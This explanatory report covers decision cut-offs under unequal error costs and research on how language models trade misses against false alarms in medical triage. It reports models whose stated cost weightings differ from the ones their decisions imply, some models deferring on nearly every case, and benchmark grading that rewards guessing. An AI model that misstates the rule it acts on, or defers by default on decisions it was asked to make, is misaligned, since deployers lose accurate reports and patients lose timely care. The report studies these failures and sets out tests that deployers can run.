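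If we assume that an AI's bias is deliberate, we can work out the costs that would justify it. Under LINEX loss, an average error of −10 with a variance of 100 implies a = 0.2. If each unit of shortage or surplus has a fixed cost, the share of estimates that are too high is enough to find the ratio of the two costs. An AI that sets a value above the eventual need three times out of four acts as if a shortage cost three times as much as a surplus. An operator who wrote down a ratio of 9 to 1 before deployment can compare it with this implied ratio of 3 to 1. This makes Cofone and Strandburg's demand that decision-makers justify a lopsided error profile somewhat more concrete, because the justification becomes a number that others can dispute.

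### The cut-off for acting

In a yes-or-no decision, a miss is failing to act when action was needed, and a false alarm is acting when it was not. *Training Language Models to Be Coherent Decision-Makers* (Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues, 2026) uses the example of a college that can offer support to a student who may drop out. Unnecessary support costs 100, and failing to support a student who then drops out costs 1,000.

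Let p be the probability that the student will drop out. Offering support has an expected cost of (1 − p) × 100, because the money is wasted only if the student would have stayed. Holding back has an expected cost of p × 1,000. The two are equal when p = 100/1,100, or 1/11, which is about 9%. The general formula is

cut-off = cost of a false alarm / (cost of a false alarm + cost of a miss).

So the college should support a student with a 10% chance of dropping out, even though nine out of ten such students would stay without help. The cut-off depends only on the cost of a miss divided by the cost of a false alarm. A ratio of 1 gives a cut-off of 50%, and a ratio of 20 gives one just under 5%.

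Pauker and Kassirer brought this reasoning into medicine. In their formula, a doctor should treat when the probability of disease is above 1/(1 + B/H), where B is the net benefit of treating a sick patient and H is the net harm of treating a healthy one. This is the same cut-off in other symbols, because failing to treat a sick patient loses B and treating a healthy one causes H.

When costs differ from case to case, the cut-off should differ too. Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, considers a bank deciding whether to refuse a credit card payment. Refusing a legitimate payment annoys the customer, which he values at a loss of $20. Refusing a fraudulent one is worth $20, since it may prevent further fraud. Approving a legitimate payment earns 2% of its value, and approving a fraudulent one loses all of it. With these figures, the bank should refuse a $10 payment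 if the probability of fraud is above 40%. The cut-off is about 15% for a $100 payment and under 4% for a $1,000 payment. A bank that used a single cut-off would refuse too many small payments or approve too many large ones.

The cost of a miss should include only the harm that acting would have prevented. Suppose a dropout costs the college 1,100 and support costs 100. If support always works, failing to support a student who will drop out leaves the college 1,000 worse off, and the cut-off is a 1/11 (9%) chance of dropping out. If support prevents only half of dropouts, it saves 550 on average, so a miss leaves the college only 450 worse off and the cut-off rises to 100/550 (18%). An operator who counts the full cost of the bad outcome will act too often, and the error is largest for the least effective actions.

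Elkan describes a different mistake in a cost table published with a well-known German loan dataset. The table lists a cost of 1 for refusing a good customer and 0 for refusing a bad one, although the bank's cash is the same after either refusal. This doesn't affect the cut-off, because the table still has the right difference between approving and refusing each kind of customer. But it distorts comparisons between different groups of customers. Elkan compares a bank that approves one good and one bad customer and refuses one of each with a bank that approves four customers who all repay. The second bank ends up 8 units better off, but the table shows a gap of 6. He advises measuring every outcome as a gain or loss from the position before the decision.

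Sometimes a decision-maker can find out more before choosing. *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (Pauker and Kassirer, 1980) replaces the single cut-off with two for a doctor who can order a test. The doctor withholds treatment below the lower cut-off, treats without testing above the upper one, and orders the test in between. Suppose a false alarm carries a loss of 1, a miss a loss of 10, and a perfectly reliable test a loss of 0.3. If the probability of disease is p, withholding treatment without testing has an expected loss of 10p, which exceeds 0.3 once p is above 3%. Treating without testing has an expected loss of 1 − p, which exceeds 0.3 until p reaches 70%. The test is therefore worthwhile when p is between 3% and 70%. The same arithmetic applies to an AI agent that can ask a person before acting, if the operator assigns a loss to the interruption.

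The formula also assumes that the loss assigned to a false alarm includes everything lost by acting now. An irreversible action needs a higher cut-off because it also removes the chance to decide later with better information.

### Noise near a crowded cut-off

Suppose an AI flags people for investigation if their estimated risk is above 9%. Without noise in its estimates, 900 people would fall just below the cut-off and 100 just above it. If random noise pushes a tenth of each group across the cut-off, the AI wrongly flags 90 people and wrongly clears 10. The noise is equally strong in both directions, but nine times as many people start just below the cut-off as just above it. The number of people flagged rises from 100 to 180, and half of them are flagged wrongly.

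When the thing the AI looks for is rare, most people have low scores, so more cases often fall just below the cut-off than just above it. In other uses, more fall just above. If 900 applicants just qualify for a benefit and 100 just fail to, noise that moves a tenth of each group across the cut-off wrongly refuses 90 people and wrongly accepts 10. An operator can predict which mistake will be more common by counting the cases just above and just below the cut-off, without knowing the individual errors.

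If the cut-off correctly reflects the harm each kind of error does, a wrong decision about someone whose true probability is close to it does little harm on average. Suppose a false alarm does 1 unit of harm and a miss does 10, which puts the cut-off at about 9%. Flagging someone whose true probability is 8% does 0.92 units of expected harm and leaving them alone does 0.80, so the mistake adds 0.12. With stronger noise, the AI will also flag people whose true probability is 2%, and each of those mistakes adds 0.78, more than six times as much. Even weak noise can overload staff, though, because the AI may flag 180 cases when managers planned for 100.

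Averaging several independent estimates helps here too, because less noise means fewer mistakes of both kinds. The operator can also correct the scores. Because the crowd is below the cut-off, a person with a noisy score of 10% has probably come from the crowd, and their true probability is likely to be lower. Applying the cut-off formula to these noisy scores therefore produces too many flags. The formula works as intended when the scores are calibrated, meaning that one in ten of the cases scored at 10% turns out to be positive. Recalibrating the scores against known outcomes lowers the ones that noise has raised.

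Scores can also lose their calibration when an operator moves a model to a new population. Elkan derives a correction for the case where only the frequency of the condition changes. It multiplies the model's odds (the probability of an event divided by the probability that it doesn't happen) by the new base odds and divides them by the old ones. Suppose half the cases in a model's training data were positive, but only 5% are in the clinic that uses it. A score of 90% means odds of 9 to 1. Multiplying by the clinic's base odds of 1/19 and dividing by the training data's base odds of 1 gives 9/19, or a probability of about 32%. A clinic that used the uncorrected 90% would greatly overestimate how many of its flagged patients were ill.

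*Calibration and Risk-Budgeted Decisions with System One Models* (Messoudi and Mansar, 2026) measured how often operators would go wrong by trusting such scores. System One models are fast models that return a score between 0 and 1 instead of text, and their makers advertise the scores as probabilities. The study tested several of them, along with some other scoring models, on six datasets for tasks such as blocking harmful messages and discarding irrelevant documents. It set a budget for the share of harmful cases among those a system lets through. If the scores were calibrated, a cut-off equal to the budget would always keep that share within the budget. Simple ways of choosing the cut-off exceeded the budget in roughly half of the settings. One model's average calibration error was 0.03 on one dataset and 0.29 on another.

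A more careful method exceeded the budget in 7.8% of settings. It uses a separate sample with known answers to test candidate cut-offs in a fixed order, and accepts a cut-off only if the sample would be unlikely under a true rate above the budget. Suppose the budget is 5% and a candidate cut-off lets through 100 cases from the sample. At the researchers' 10% error level, the method accepts the cut-off if one of those cases is harmful and rejects it if two are, even though 2% is well below the budget. If no cut-off passes, the system blocks everything. This caution makes the system somewhat less useful, because it blocks more harmless cases than it would with perfect knowledge. The method also requires the sample to resemble the cases the system will meet later.

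### Keeping the probability apart from the costs

Many forecasters would object to shifting an estimate toward the less harmful mistake, because they think a forecast should describe only what is likely. Some weather forecasters, for example, overstate the chance of rain, perhaps because people resent unexpected rain more than unexpected sunshine. A farmer who needs to know whether it will stay dry for the harvest then gets worse information.

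The objection is right about forecasts, but the number of loaves to bake is an action. An AI can report its honest probabilities, and the operator can apply the costs when choosing what to do. Elkan recommends this approach for classifiers, which are models that sort cases into categories. Classifiers that aim for the highest accuracy act as if the cut-off were 50%. To get the effect of a cut-off of 1/11, developers can instead keep only one in ten of the negative training examples. But this discards data, and a case with a true probability of 1/11 then gets a score of 50%, so the scores are no longer accurate probabilities. The developers have to retrain the model whenever the costs change. Elkan also argues that removing examples this way has little effect on some standard kinds of classifier, so it may not produce the intended decisions.

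Building costs into the forecast can also lead people to count them twice. Suppose the bakery's forecasting team reports 112.8 instead of 100 because shortages are expensive, and the baker adds another 12.8 for the same reason. The bakery then bakes 125.6 loaves and loses about 25.80 euros a day instead of 17.50.

A single forecast usually doesn't give users enough information to choose the best number for their own costs. If the standard deviation is 10, a forecast of 112.8 could be an unbiased mean, or it could be a mean of 100 raised to 112.8 because a shortage costs 9 times as much as a surplus. A second user who pays 9 for each surplus unit and 1 for each shortage should order 100 if the forecast is unbiased and 87.2 if it was raised, but can't tell which applies. Reporting the unbiased mean isn't enough either, because the best number of loaves in the table above ranged from 102.6 to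 125.6 while the mean stayed at 100. The AI therefore needs to report the whole distribution, or at least several quantiles of it. For a yes-or-no event, a single probability is the whole distribution, so one number is enough.

A simulation by Gneiting (2009), in *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts*, shows how the best-informed forecaster can lose when someone asks for one number without saying how it will be used. Three forecasters predicted a volatile asset price on 100,000 days. A statistician knew exactly how the price behaved and always gave its true mean for that day. An optimist always said 5, and a pessimist always said 0.05. The pessimist had a lower average absolute error than the statistician, 0.96 against 0.97, because the median minimizes absolute error and the statistician gave the mean. The optimist won on relative error, which divides each error by the forecast. A statistician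 who knew in advance that absolute error would be used had an average error of 0.86. Gneiting concludes that anyone who requests a single number should either disclose the scoring rule beforehand or name the quantity they want, such as the mean or a particular quantile.

Keeping the probability estimate separate from the decision also makes an AI easier to test. Yamin and colleagues ask a model for a probability based on the evidence alone, then show it the same evidence with the costs of mistakes. The costs should change the model's decision but not its probability, and some language models fail this test.

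### Who sets the costs

The cost of each mistake is a judgement about how much different people's losses matter, and knowing how to build a model gives a developer no special authority to make it. When both mistakes fall on the same person, that person's own values should decide. Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues (2018), in *The threshold model revisited*, show how to include them in decisions about patients who have already had a blood clot. Anticoagulant drugs reduce the risk of another clot but can cause serious bleeding. The cut-off for the risk of another clot is

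cut-off = v × (risk of harm from the drug) / (share of clots that the drug prevents),

where v is how bad the patient considers that harm compared with a clot. Suppose the drug prevents 80% of clots and causes a serious bleed in 2% of patients. A patient who considers the two equally bad should take it if the risk of another clot is above 2.5%. For a patient who considers a bleed twice as bad, the cut-off is 5%. If their risk is 4%, the drug suits one of them and not the other, although the medical facts are the same.

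When the two mistakes harm different people, such as a lender and its applicants, neither side should set the ratio alone, since each would favour itself. A public body, or an institution that answers to both groups, is better placed to set and publish it. Liu, Ding and colleagues (2026) argue in *Misaligned Clinical Risk Classification and Cost Asymmetry in Open-Weight Large Language Models* that before a hospital adopts decision software, the software's built-in trade-off should match the hospital's own policy, even an unwritten one.

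Any cut-off implies a ratio between the harms of the two mistakes, even if nobody has stated it. Acting when the probability is above 30% implies that a miss is 70/30, or about 2.3 times, as bad as a false alarm. People who refuse to put a monetary value on a missed cancer or a false accusation can still judge whether that ratio is defensible, and if it isn't, the cut-off is wrong. It is often easier to agree on a range than on a single number. If doctors agree that a miss is between 5 and 20 times as bad as a false alarm, the cut-off lies between about 5% and 17%, and only patients whose probability falls in that range need further discussion.

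A range of ratios also requires a different way of judging models. The Brier score is the mean squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event occurred and 0 if it didn't. Up to a constant factor, it equals the loss from decisions based on those probabilities, averaged over all cut-offs from 0 to 1. *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* (Flores, Schiff and colleagues, 2025) proposes a version that counts only the cut-offs in a plausible range, such as 5% to 17%. Its review of papers at three major machine-learning conferences found that most relied on a single fixed cut-off or on how many of the top-ranked cases were correct. A model that scores better on either measure can still be the worse choice at the cut-off a clinic needs.

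If nobody decides how much worse one mistake is than the other, the system will still act on some ratio. A classifier with a 50% cut-off, for example, treats the two mistakes as equally bad. Suppose 1,000 patients each have a 20% chance of a disease, and a miss is 10 times as bad as a false alarm. The classifier would leave them all untreated and miss 200 cases. If a false alarm causes one unit of harm, those misses cause 2,000 units, while treating everyone would have caused 800. Experts can inherit thresholds in a similar way. Djulbegovic and colleagues note that many guidelines class a five-year risk of another clot above 30% as high and 3% or less as low, and that it is unclear how these thresholds were calculated.

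Language models also have default cut-offs that nobody chose. When Liu and colleagues asked Llama 3.1 8B to label women as high or low risk for diabetes without telling it anything about costs, it labelled 88% of those with diabetes high risk, but also 51% of those without it. In one version of the college example, Yamin and colleagues left out the cost of unnecessary support. No cut-off can be worked out without that cost, so they counted an answer as correct only if the model gave its probability, named the missing cost, and declined to choose.

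## How language models weigh misses against false alarms

Most research on how language models weigh misses against false alarms comes from medicine, where one mistake is usually much worse than the other. If a chatbot sends a healthy person to an emergency department, it wastes their evening and some of the department's time, but if it tells a seriously ill person to wait, they may die.

### The ChatGPT Health test

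OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a version of its chatbot for health questions, on 7 January 2026. Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues began testing it two days later for *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (2026). They wrote 30 medical scenarios, each in one version with measurements such as blood tests and one without. They also varied the patient's race and sex, whether someone had commented on how serious the symptoms were, and whether the patient faced a barrier to care such as work or insurance. For each of the resulting 960 prompts, the chatbot had to choose between monitoring at home, seeing a doctor within weeks, seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours, and going to the emergency department now. Three physicians judged which answers were right.

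Of the 64 answers about clear emergencies, 33 told the patient to see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours. Of the 128 answers about people who could safely stay at home, 83 told them to see a doctor, mostly at an ordinary appointment. These errors partly cancel out in the average urgency of the advice, but an unnecessary appointment for one person doesn't help another whose emergency the chatbot missed.

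The 52% miss rate comes from only two illnesses. The chatbot missed 28 of 32 emergencies involving an asthma attack that an inhaler had not stopped, and 5 of 32 involving diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood. It missed none of 128 textbook emergencies, such as strokes and severe allergic reactions. In its explanation of the asthma case, the chatbot mentioned rising carbon dioxide in the blood as an early warning sign but gave more weight to the patient's ability to speak in full sentences. In borderline cases, where the physicians accepted either emergency care or a visit within 24 to 48 hours, it chose the less urgent option 73% of the time.

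A spokesperson for OpenAI told Pulse, a magazine for British family doctors, that the study did not reflect how people typically use the product.

### Good rankings and a high cut-off

A chatbot can miss an emergency because it doesn't recognise the danger, or because it recognises the danger but sets its cut-off for recommending emergency care too high. Better medical knowledge would fix the first problem, and better instructions might fix the second. Yamin, Kelly and colleagues (2026) re-analysed the test in *High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models* to find out which problem caused the missed emergencies. They excluded the 384 borderline cases that might have needed emergency care, leaving 64 emergencies and 512 other cases. Of these, ChatGPT Health caught 48% of the emergencies and wrongly sent about 10% of the other patients to the emergency department.

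To judge a model's medical knowledge separately from its cut-off, the researchers asked it for the probability that each patient needed emergency care. For every possible cut-off on those probabilities, they recorded the share of emergencies caught and the share of other patients wrongly referred. Plotting one share against the other gives a receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. The area under this curve (AUROC), the same measure as the AUC in the search experiment described earlier, shows how reliably the model ranks emergencies above other cases.

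Four models, each using a high level of reasoning, had AUROCs between 0.95 and 0.99: GPT-5-mini (which ChatGPT Health reportedly ran on), GPT-5.4, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Claude Fable 5. Without guidance on how to weigh misses against false alarms, the three models other than GPT-5-mini caught 94% to 100% of the emergencies, with false-alarm rates of 12% to 28%.

Whether ChatGPT Health did worse than these models depends on how much worse a miss is than a false alarm. If a miss is five times as bad, ChatGPT Health's 33 misses and roughly 51 false alarms add up to 216 units of harm. A model that combined the others' lowest catch rate with their highest false-alarm rate would have about 4 misses and 143 false alarms, or 163 units. If the two mistakes were equally bad, ChatGPT Health would have the lower total, 84 against 147.

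The AUROCs are less impressive than they look because the 64 emergencies are all variations on four descriptions of two illnesses. When the researchers added the textbook emergencies and counted the borderline cases as emergencies, the four models' AUROCs fell to 0.88–0.94, which is still high.

Yamin and colleagues could not test ChatGPT Health itself, because the version that Ramaswamy's team used is no longer available and OpenAI has not disclosed its instructions, safeguards or exact settings. GPT-5-mini is a reasonable substitute, since its decisions agreed with the published ones more often than those of any other model they tried. But a high cut-off does not fully explain the missed emergencies. A cut-off on GPT-5-mini's probabilities that gave a 10% false-alarm rate would have caught more emergencies than ChatGPT Health did. Changing the cut-off moves a system along its curve, and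 ChatGPT Health was below GPT-5-mini's curve. The researchers suggest that ChatGPT Health may not have applied one consistent trade-off between misses and false alarms.

The format of the question may also have contributed. ChatGPT Health had to choose one of four letters, including a middle option to see a doctor within two days, while the re-analysis asked the models only whether the patient should go to the emergency department now. In *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) gave six other models the same four emergency descriptions, without the added variations. With the original prompt, the models missed 17% of the emergencies. When the researchers rewrote the cases as ordinary messages from patients, the models missed 50% if they could answer freely and 21% if they had to answer with one letter.

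All the free-text misses recommended same-day care, which the grading counted as less urgent than going to the emergency department now. Free text did better in a separate test with a differently written asthma case. Gemini 3.1 Pro sent the patient to the emergency department in none of 25 answers when it had to pick a letter, and in all 25 when it answered in its own words. OpenAI was therefore right that the format matters, but these results do not show that ordinary use is safer.

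Newer models still make both kinds of mistake. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* examined 150 answers per model to questions about breathing problems. ChatGPT-5.5 recommended too little urgency in 7 answers and too much in 8, so its mistakes almost balanced, but 4 of the 7 were among the 50 high-risk cases. Gemini 3.5 Flash recommended too little urgency in 14 answers and too much in 10, and Grok 4.1 recommended too little in 20 and too much in 11.

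### Recovering a cost ratio from choices

Any cut-off implies how bad a miss is relative to a false alarm, so a model's choices show how it weighs the two if its probabilities are known. If a model refers nearly everyone whose probability of an emergency it estimates at above 20%, and almost nobody below that, it acts as if a miss were four times as bad as a false alarm, even if nobody gave it that number.

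Real choices are less tidy, so researchers fit a curve to them. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, use a standard method from economics. Let p be the model's stated probability of an emergency, M the cost of a miss and A the cost of a false alarm. The method assumes that the larger the difference between the expected costs of holding back, pM, and of referring the patient, (1 − p)A, the more reliably the model picks the cheaper action. For a choice between two actions, this gives

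log-odds of referring = pM − (1 − p)A = −A + p(M + A).

The log-odds of referral, meaning the logarithm of the probability of referring divided by the probability of not referring, form a straight line in p, so an ordinary logistic regression can estimate A and M. If the line equals −2 at p = 0 and has a slope of 12, then A = 2 and M = 10. The model then weighs a miss five times as heavily as a false alarm, and its cut-off is 2/12, or about 17%. It refers 31% of patients whose probability is 10%, and 83% of those whose probability is 30%. A line that starts at −20 with a slope of 120 gives the same ratio and cut-off, but the model refers almost nobody at 10% and almost everybody at 30%. A steeper line means that the model applies its cut-off more consistently.

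Yamin, Tang and colleagues ask for the probability and the decision in separate conversations, so that neither answer influences the other. The method is fairly robust to imprecise probabilities. When they added random noise that changed the probabilities by about 10% on average, the typical recovered ratio moved by no more than 2.5%.

A recovered ratio is calculated from a model's decisions and its own probabilities, which may be wrong. Suppose a model refers patients when it puts their chance of an emergency above 30%, which implies a ratio of about 2.3. If only 9% of the patients it puts at 30% turn out to have an emergency, its referrals are as cautious as those of a well-calibrated model with a ratio of about 10. Most of the models in the triage re-analysis had poorly calibrated probabilities, so the two ratios could differ widely.

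### Default ratios and stated ratios

Yamin and colleagues recovered the default ratios of six models, each at three reasoning levels, using all 1,248 cases from the original test. The prompts did not mention how serious each kind of error was. Every combination of model and reasoning level favoured avoiding misses, some much more strongly than others. The ratio also changed with the reasoning level within the same model, so an operator who turns reasoning down to save money may change the cut-off without knowing it. For most combinations, a single ratio explained between 80% and 100% of the decisions.

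They then told the models in plain language how much worse one mistake was than the other, using seven ratios from 1:100 to 100:1. GPT-5.4 followed the instruction closely at every reasoning level. GPT-5-mini and the DeepSeek models followed it well with reasoning on, but hardly adjusted with reasoning off. Claude Fable 5 and Claude Sonnet 5 adjusted in the right direction but not far enough, especially at the extremes, so a deployer who asked either of them for 100:1 would get a more cautious system, but not as cautious as requested.

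Telling GPT-5-mini with reasoning that a miss was five or ten times as bad as a false alarm raised the share of emergencies it caught by roughly 50%, without increasing unnecessary referrals. Lowering the referral cut-off alone would normally increase both, so the instruction probably also made the model's decisions more consistent with its own probabilities.

For operators who weigh misses against false alarms outside the model, as Elkan recommends, the researchers suggest testing each possible cut-off on a modest set of cases that local doctors have reviewed, then keeping the one whose mistakes do the least total harm. Suppose a miss counts ten times as much as a false alarm, and a model reports 30% for patients whose real risk is 9%. The procedure finds a cut-off near 30%, so the poor calibration does little damage. It keeps working as long as the model ranks patients well and the link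 between its probabilities and real outcomes does not change.

### The ratio a model states and the one it acts on

Yamin, Tang and colleagues had four models from 2025 make decisions on four medical problems: heart disease, diabetes, fever in children and colic in infants. The models could diagnose the condition, rule it out, or defer the decision. The researchers inferred from each model's choices how heavily it weighed a miss, a false alarm and a deferral, and separately asked it how heavily each should count. They then counted how many of the model's decisions each set of weightings would have produced.

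| Model | Costs the model stated | Costs recovered from its choices | Recovered costs when the prompt included its own probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 24% | 82% | 87% |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 58% | 75% | 100% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 55% | 61% | 85% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 41% | 73% | 95% |

The costs that GPT-5 stated with minimal reasoning predicted its decisions worse than choosing at random among the three actions, which would match a third of them. The models typically said that misses were worse, relative to false alarms, than their decisions implied. For example, a model might say that a miss is 10 times as bad as a false alarm, which implies a cut-off of 9%, but decide as if its cut-off were 40%. A deployer who relied on the stated ratio would wrongly expect the model to act on a patient with a 20% risk.

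Part of the gap may arise because the prompt asked what the costs should be, and a model may reasonably answer with an ideal that differs from the rule it follows. This does not make the stated ratio any more useful to a deployer, because patients are affected by the model's decisions, not the ratio it states.

The last column of the table shows that models are much more consistent when the prompt contains a probability, even one the same model produced earlier. But adding a probability also changed how they weighed the possible outcomes. Some models that had deferred on nearly every case, as if deferring did almost no harm, made more diagnoses when given one. Correcting a model's probabilities therefore didn't reduce harm in the way the researchers had predicted from how it originally weighed those outcomes.

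Stating the intended costs usually moved the recovered ratio in the right direction, though some models fell short of the target and others overshot it. In a minority of cases, the ratio moved the wrong way, most often with DeepSeek R1. GPT-5 with high reasoning landed near the target most often.

### Small models that contradict their own probabilities

Many organisations can't use the largest models because their data must stay on their own computers or because they need fast, cheap answers. Yamin and colleagues also tested six small open-weight models from the Gemma 4 and Qwen3.5 families. They took 200 cases from 20 datasets and combined each with five pairs of costs. They described the costs in eight ways, including as an insurance premium, a bet, and a choice between a flat fee and a payment that depends on the outcome.

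When the models had to answer directly, between a quarter and a half of their decisions contradicted the probability in the same answer. For example, a model might estimate the risk at 20% and decide not to act, even though the costs made acting worthwhile above 9%. The larger models were hardly better. Mentioning the costs also shifted the probabilities by roughly 0.16 to 0.24, after allowing for random variation, although the evidence had not changed. Asking for step-by-step reasoning cut the contradiction rate to between 5% and 8% for three of the models, but the rate for the smaller ones was still 15% to 50%.

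The researchers then fine-tuned the models by continuing their training on examples of the desired behaviour. Each example paired the probability the model gave before seeing any costs with the action that followed from that probability. The training taught the models to act on their own estimates but did not make those estimates more accurate.

Fine-tuning for direct answers reduced contradictions in every model and cut the shift in probabilities to between 0.02 and 0.12. The improvement carried over to subjects left out of training, such as a different industry, but less well to unfamiliar ways of describing the costs. When training left out a whole type of description, such as everything involving bets and contracts, between 16% and 43% of direct decisions still contradicted the stated probability. Fine-tuning on step-by-step answers worked best on familiar descriptions, where less than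 2% of decisions from three models contained a contradiction. But on an unfamiliar type of description, three of the six models did worse than with step-by-step prompting and no training.

### When the size of the cost has little effect

A model can notice which mistake is worse without taking account of how much worse it is. Liu and colleagues tested this by adding costs to the diabetes labelling task described earlier. They gave four models the records of 768 women, with 11 cost ratios from 20:1 to 1:20 in three wordings. A model should lean further towards the label "high risk" when a miss is 20 times as costly as a false alarm than when it is twice as costly. If a false alarm is the costlier mistake, the same increase should move the model further towards "low risk".

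Only 2 of the 12 combinations of model and wording moved in the right direction both when misses were given more weight and when false alarms were. These were the two larger models, Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen 2.5 32B, with the original wording. Llama's answers moved the right way for 99.9% of the women when misses were given more weight, and for 79% when false alarms were. Both models failed when the same trade-off was worded differently. In one rewording, Qwen 2.5 32B leaned towards "low risk" as misses were given more weight. In most of the failures, a larger number pushed the answer the same way whichever mistake it referred to, as if the models were reacting to the number and not to its meaning.

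Simple classifiers could extract the patient's risk from the language models' internal activations about as accurately as conventional statistical models could predict it. They could also identify which mistake the prompt had described as worse. The language models mostly failed to combine these two pieces of information.

These models date from 2024, and the test read each answer from the first word, with no reasoning. Newer models did much better on triage, which suggests the failure is not permanent. But GPT-5-mini and the newer DeepSeek models also ignored stated ratios when reasoning was off, so a company that uses a cheap model without reasoning to sort thousands of cases could still have this problem.

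### How grading rewards guessing

Models may make poor decisions partly because of how developers grade them. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that most benchmarks give one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model that guesses among four options earns 0.25 points on average, so developers who select for high scores favor models that guess over models that answer "I don't know".

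They propose that the instructions state a confidence target t, and that each wrong answer lose t/(1 − t) points. If a model's chance of being right is p, answering earns

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

points on average. This is greater than zero only when p is greater than t, so a model that wants the highest score should answer when its confidence is above the target and otherwise abstain. The penalty is 1 point for a target of 50%, 3 points for 75% and 9 points for 90%. This is the familiar cut-off formula with a wrong answer as the false alarm, at a cost of t/(1 − t), and a withheld correct answer as the miss, at a cost of 1. Ordinary benchmarks set the cost of the false alarm to zero, which makes the cut-off zero as well.

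The argument explains why models answer when they should abstain, but it doesn't explain the ratios in the triage study. Grading yes-or-no answers by accuracy would favour a ratio of 1, and the default ratios in that study were all higher. The argument also doesn't predict the results of the medical study in which some models deferred on nearly every case. The prompt in that study asked whether the model could make a decision, so abstaining was an ordinary answer. Training for caution in medical settings may also have pushed the models toward deferring.

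In the experiment by Yamin and colleagues described earlier, half of the prompts lacked one or both costs. Before fine-tuning, small models answering directly correctly identified whether a cost was missing, and if so which, in only 11% to 43% of cases. After fine-tuning on examples, they did so in 85% to 99.7%, but they then chose the wrong action on 12% to 27% of the prompts that included both costs. The researchers got better results by using one fine-tuned model to check whether the costs were there and another to make the decision.

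This shows that developers can teach small models when to abstain, but the training used worked examples, not a penalty of t/(1 − t). A stated penalty would work only if the model responds correctly to its size, and most combinations in the diabetes study did not. The model must also know how likely it is to be right.

### A test for deployers

A deployer can check a model's cost ratio without access to its internals. The deployer first writes down the intended ratio, before seeing any results, and then collects a few hundred past cases, many of them near the expected cut-off. For each case, the deployer asks the model several times for the probability of the event, in separate conversations that don't mention costs or actions, and averages the answers.

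The question put to the model should be about the probability of the event, such as the patient needing emergency care, rather than the model's confidence in its own advice. In *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026), 95.6% of the chatbots' 1,665 confidence ratings were "high", including those for all 23 emergencies they missed, so ratings like these can't separate good decisions from bad ones.

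Next, the deployer asks for the decision in new conversations, with the same instructions and answer format that real users will get. The table shows possible results for 200 patients when the intended ratio is 10:1. The last column gives the expected harm from decisions on the wrong side of the 9% cut-off, counting a false alarm as one unit and assuming the probabilities are accurate.

| Average probability the model gave | Patients | Patients referred | Extra harm |
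|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | 80 | 4 | 2 |
| 15% | 40 | 8 | 21 |
| 25% | 30 | 15 | 26 |
| 40% | 30 | 24 | 20 |
| 70% | 20 | 20 | 0 |

The model refers half the patients whose risk it estimates at about 25%, which implies that it treats a miss as 0.75/0.25 = 3 times as serious as a false alarm. The deployer intended a ratio more than three times as high. Nearly all the extra harm comes from patients whose risk the model estimated at between 15% and 40% but whom it didn't refer.

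Before changing anything, the deployer should compare the model's probabilities with the patients' outcomes. If only 9% of the patients in the 25% group had an emergency, the model's probabilities are too high but its cut-off is close to the right place. If about 25% did, the probabilities are about right and the cut-off needs to change.

The simplest remedy is to state the 10:1 ratio in the prompt and repeat the test. If the recovered ratio stays well below 10, the deployer can use separate software to compare the model's probabilities with a fixed cut-off. The deployer should also try two or three other wordings of the ratio, and reverse which mistake is worse. A model is not using the ratio reliably if it responds to one wording but not another, or if its decisions shift in the same direction when the ratio is reversed. Removing the ratio from the prompt shows whether the model's output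 includes a request for it or the model uses a default without saying so.

The results hold only for the model, reasoning level, wording and answer format tested. Changing any of them can move the cut-off, so the deployer should repeat the test after each change, including when the supplier updates the model.

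## Staying clear of a danger level, once and over many rounds

Some harm increases suddenly when a quantity passes a certain level. For example, a bridge carries every lorry below a certain weight but may collapse under a heavier one. This danger level exists whatever anyone decides, unlike a cut-off, which a decision-maker chooses.

### The chance of crossing

Suppose an AI directs the loading of grain lorries that use a bridge with a limit of 40 tonnes. It aims for 36 tonnes, and the actual weights follow a bell curve around that average with a standard deviation of 2 tonnes. The margin is the distance from the average to the danger level, here 4 tonnes. The chance of crossing depends only on the margin divided by the spread:

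chance of crossing = 1 − Φ(margin / σ).

Φ(z) is the share of a bell curve that lies below the point z standard deviations above its average. A margin of two standard deviations gives a 2.3% chance that a lorry is overweight. If the standard deviation doubles to 4 tonnes, the same margin is one standard deviation and the chance rises to 15.9%. The average load is still 36 tonnes and the errors still average to zero, but about seven times as many lorries are overweight.

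The effect of spread reverses when the average is already past the danger level. If the AI aims for 42 tonnes, 84% of lorries are overweight with a standard deviation of 2 tonnes but only 69% with a standard deviation of 4, because wider errors bring more of them back under the limit. Making this AI more consistent would put more lorries over the limit, so the operator needs to lower the average first. Operators may not realise that the average is past the limit, for example if the AI aims for 36 tonnes and corrosion has reduced the bridge's real limit to 34.

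### How wide a margin to choose

An operator can start by choosing an acceptable chance of crossing the danger level. On a bell curve, a 1% chance requires a margin of 2.33 standard deviations, 0.1% requires 3.09, and 0.01% requires 3.72. For the lorries, that is 4.7, 6.2 and 7.4 tonnes.

A margin has a cost, which here is the grain left behind. Suppose each tonne of unused capacity costs 20 euros a trip and each overweight lorry costs 5,000 euros in fines and repairs. With a margin of m tonnes and a standard deviation of 2, the expected cost of a trip is

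20m + 5,000 × (1 − Φ(m/2)).

Widening the margin saves money until the extra lost capacity costs more than the crossings it prevents. That point is 5.6 tonnes, where 0.26% of lorries are overweight and a trip costs about 125 euros, compared with about 194 euros at the original margin of 4 tonnes.

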